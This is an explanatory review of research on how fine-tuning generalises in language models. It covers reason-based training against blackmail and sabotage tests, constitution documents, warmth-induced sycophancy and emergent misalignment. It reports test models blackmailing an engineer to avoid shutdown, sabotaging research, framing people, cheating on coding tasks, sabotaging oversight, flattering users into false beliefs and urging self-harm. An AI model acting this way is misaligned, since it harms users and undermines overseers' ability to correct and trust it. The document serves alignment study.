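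A high score shows that a model expresses concern for animals, but not that it gives them the right weight. One criterion rewards mentioning large-scale harm to animals even when the user hasn't raised the subject, which some users would consider thoughtful and others intrusive. The scoring may also favour the documents' style, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. In a separate comparison, its documents led to higher scores (46.7%) than documents by Grok 4 Fast (37.3%) or Claude Haiku 4.5 (38.4%).

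The documents also left out any claim that animals matter morally. They presented concern for welfare as a practice of competent institutions that brings efficiency and innovation. The prior is therefore partly a factual claim, which could be false in a given case. A model that learned the value in this form might abandon it when treating animals well is expensive, which is where people disagree most. The test may not detect this, because its criterion for minimising harm covers only alternatives that cost little more.

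## Language models fine-tuned on principles or on examples

Developers usually correct a fault in a finished assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of the behaviour they want. An example shows what to do in one situation, but many rules would lead to the same action there. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may have learned to respect human oversight, to keep personal secrets, or just to avoid threats in emails. Stating the reasons for an action rules out some of these possibilities. A model that learns the reasons should therefore need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

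### Adding reasons to the examples

The most direct measurement of this saving comes from experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The tests place a model in a fictional organisation and give it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, the model reads emails revealing that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The main measure is the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which offer opportunities for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

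The researchers first trained the model on similar cases. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats is competing with a rival system, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The dataset contained about 10,000 such transcripts (30 million tokens), and the assistant resisted the temptation in all of them. Training on them lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but the new answers more often explained the ethical considerations. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. (The explanations were part of the visible answer, because these transcripts contained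 no private reasoning.)

A dataset that looked much less like the tests worked even better. In it, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

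| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, correct behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Three million tokens of advice therefore did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, the 28-fold saving that Kutasov and colleagues report. Both datasets contain reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how much data reasons save compared with plain examples. Thirty million tokens of plain examples left the rate at 15%, and the experiment doesn't show whether more would lower it to 1%, so that saving can't be calculated. The 28-fold figure also comes from one size of advice dataset, at a point where both methods had little room left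 to improve.

### What the final rewrite adds

The researchers produced the advice in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. For each section, they generated scenarios in which someone needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the person's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude answered it, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
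6. Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misconduct to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, but leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than no training at all. The saving therefore depended almost entirely on how well the answers expressed the constitution, and advice about dilemmas was not enough to produce it.

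The rewrite changed the quality of the answers as well as their content. A second draft is usually clearer and more careful than a first, whatever text the writer has consulted. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having Claude rewrite the answers with general writing advice instead of the constitution, but they report no such comparison. The same problem affects the test-like cases, where the extra instruction may have made the answers more thorough as well as more principled.

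The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice that it had written and revised itself. The model could already give good answers when shown the relevant section of the constitution, and training made it act in line with those answers without the section. The data saving therefore depends on what the model had learned about ethics in earlier training, and a model without that knowledge might need far more than 3 million tokens. That figure also includes only the training text, not the several drafts behind each example or the work that went into the constitution.

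### Tests unlike the training data

A model trained on cases that resemble a test may learn to pass the test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this with an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on the test-like cases nearly eliminated misconduct on the three tests but did not reduce it on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

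Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic used the newer methods for Opus 4.5 but also changed other parts of the training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

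Training a model on near copies of a test also makes the test less useful. A low score normally suggests that the model would behave well in other tempting situations. After such training, the score no longer supports that conclusion, and developers may miss a problem that is still there.

More varied training data helped even when the variety was unrelated to ethics. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to handle harmful requests in ordinary chat. They gave some of these conversations more varied instructions and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Misconduct then fell faster on the tests that tempt models to misbehave, where models do use tools. Safety training without tools had apparently taught the model, in part, to behave well when a conversation looked like chat.

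### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude misbehaved in the original tests because its safety training contained almost no cases of this kind, so it relied on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Those expectations are the alignment prior that Tice and colleagues studied. In one test, misconduct was more common when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

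The researchers tried to change this prior by training models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The models still received ordinary chat training afterwards. A large collection that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

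These documents did not save data as the advice did. Training on more than 300 million tokens of them, about a hundred times the size of the advice dataset, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The two results are not directly comparable because the tests and starting models differed. Documents may still be the better way to teach what the constitution says, since models trained on the same material as questions and answers remembered it less accurately.

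A model can know the constitution without acting on it. Baines and colleagues' clerk recited a charter that it no longer followed. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less often. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

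The benefit of the documents also survived reinforcement learning, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction. OpenAI used reasoning training with no safety content, and found that the harm done by documents about misaligned AIs then tended to disappear. The results may differ because of the later training, the documents or the models. Kutasov and colleagues' results all come from one developer's models, mostly small and medium-sized, and they warn that other developers may not get the same results.

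### What else a trained value changes

A method that makes one lesson affect many situations can also have unintended effects. Liu and colleagues measured these effects on a scale from −1 to 1 in their study of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Suppose a model scores an average of 0.6 for favouring honesty when honesty conflicts with something else. If training it to be considerate raises the score to 0.7, the effect is 0.25, because the score has risen by a quarter of the gap between 0.6 and the maximum of 1. If the score instead falls to 0.45, it has lost a quarter of its original value, so the effect is −0.25.

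Similarity in the models' internal activity predicted these effects better than written descriptions of the values did. No measure of similarity could predict them perfectly, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while some effects are stronger in one direction. For example, honesty training might change considerateness more than considerateness training changes honesty.

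The internal similarities correlated strongly across the models (0.84 on average), so a side effect in one model may help predict side effects in another. Liu and colleagues used these similarities to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups, concerned roughly with relationships, rigour, the welfare of society and integrity. These groups matched the side effects of training better than two existing classifications did. A developer could use such a map to choose what to test after training a value, but it would miss many side effects, because their correlation with internal similarity was only 0.45.

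Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight versions of three open models on each of 15 values to look for particular side effects. The values included empathy, honesty and privacy, with deception and violence for comparison. Training on one value also increased the expression of related values and sometimes of opposed ones. Positive values made the models safer. But every value made their language more human-like, which made them more validating and more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

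Sycophancy that appears after training on every value, including violence, probably comes partly from the data or the training method. The researchers used existing pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person or a language model had marked one as better. They rewarded whichever answer expressed the target value, even if the original judge had rejected it. By their count, this reversed the original judgement in more than half of the pairs for both empathy and honesty. The models may therefore have learned faults that had led to those rejections. Training on pairs reversed at random would show how much of the sycophancy comes from the reversals.

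The labels are also uncertain. When people checked a sample, they recognised the intended value in 99% of the answers chosen for violence but only 38% of those chosen for empathy. The models trained on "empathy" therefore learned from answers that many readers would not have called empathetic. The researchers suspect that people expect empathy from any assistant and so don't notice it.

### Warmth and agreement

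A more tightly controlled experiment found that training a model to be warm can make it less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and language models and had each answer rewritten in a warmer style. The new answers expressed more empathy and used more informal and validating language, but were meant to keep the same content. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small open model to GPT-4o, on the new answers.

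The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when users stated a false belief. In an example from the paper, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

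Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- They wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style changed their error rates by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall.

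The training answers were not supposed to contain extra mistakes, so the models must have learned the link between warmth and agreement elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues think it comes from human writing. People who want to seem warm often soften difficult truths or tell white lies, so a model trained on their writing learns to associate warmth with these habits. Fine-tuning the model to be warm then brings out the habits too.

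Kutasov and colleagues rely on the same tendency when they hope that teaching a model some of the traits in the constitution will bring out the rest of the character it describes. This saves data when developers want all the traits that usually occur together. In the case of warmth, the model's prior described people accurately but was a bad guide to what the developers wanted. The standard tests did not reveal the problem, and the cold models show that developers can find its source by training on an opposite style.

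### From insecure code to broad misconduct

The effects of harmful training can spread in the same way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a quick way to make money, and advocating the eradication of humans.

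*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in Betley and colleagues' experiments, the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Security flaws alone therefore don't cause it, and the apparent reason for writing them seems to affect what the model learns. An assistant that adds flaws without telling the user looks malicious, while one that writes them for a lesson looks helpful.

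In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect ones.

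Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The model received only a score, which was higher when its own answer was wrong and which contains much less information than a bad answer written out by another system. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. In terms of priors, the model needed little evidence because broad misalignment already had a fair amount of weight.

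Correction can be just as quick. After the training on insecure code, 200 examples of good answers were enough to suppress the misconduct. But experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggest caution about such results. There, too, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misconduct almost at once, but mainly because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers removed this difference, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

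More natural training data gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not make it broadly misaligned. Incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. By contrast, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted did too, to a lesser extent. Good answers are unlikely to teach malice, so part of the effect may come from the model losing some of its earlier safety training.

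### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to characters that a model learned about in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after the harmful training. They then strengthened or weakened the leading candidates to see how the model's behaviour changed. The feature that most strongly controlled misconduct was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

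Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single one produced misconduct in up to 62% of answers. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and people who set out to do harm. Researchers would still have to train a model without these stories to test whether the stories created the features. Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from one model's pretraining data, and training it on bad advice still made it broadly misaligned, which makes sense if the relevant villains are mostly human.

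Zhang and colleagues cite another explanation, by Soligo and colleagues, that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than to be harmful in only one subject. This would reflect the preference for simplicity that learners need to generalise, since "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else". Zhang and colleagues tried to produce a model that was harmful only about money by varying how fast it learned from risky financial advice. None of their training schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better on other subjects.

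They also found that the model's later answers were more harmful on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training explained between 20% and 50% of this variation. Some of the rest must depend on the training data, since different datasets led to different patterns in the same model.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in different ways. Models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no increase in misconduct, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the wording of the tests explains the effect. The researchers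 consider the cause an open question because the studies supporting each explanation used different models, data and measurements.

### Similarity to the training cases

The evidence so far suggests that values generalise easily, but some researchers have found the opposite for moral judgement. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to name the moral principle at stake in a short description of a situation. In the dataset, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother both count as subversion of authority, though the two descriptions share almost no words.

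The researchers trained BERT, the 2018 model that Frazier and colleagues used for the children's comic, on between 1,000 and 210,000 examples. With more examples, its accuracy on new situations did not improve on one dataset and improved only slightly on another. When the same model learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, its accuracy kept rising and approached 100%.

<br>

Liu, Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned two newer models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write a rule of thumb for each situation or to judge the action. Having the models name the moral principle first improved their answers. On one dataset, the overlap between one model's written judgements and the dataset's own doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small piece of evidence for teaching principles. But after analysing the models' internal activity, the researchers conclude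 that the gains came mainly from similarity between the new situations and ones in the training data. They doubt that current training methods can teach moral reasoning that works in unfamiliar situations.

The flat accuracy curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It is usually obvious whether a film review is positive, but people often disagree about which moral principle a situation involves. If the labels are partly arbitrary, a model can't predict them all correctly, however much data it has. BERT is also very small by current standards. Overlap with a reference answer measures wording, so it can penalise a sound judgement that uses different words.

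The finding about similarity is harder to set aside, but it doesn't by itself show that moral training fails. All the learners in Wynn and colleagues' experiments generalised by similarity, and they did well when the similarities they relied on matched people's judgements. Generalisation therefore depends on which cases a model treats as alike. Advice about a power grid and an opportunity for blackmail have little vocabulary in common, yet training on such advice reduced blackmail. Claude's internal representation may connect the two through something like respect for oversight, a link that BERT could not have made. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

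Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, and they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.
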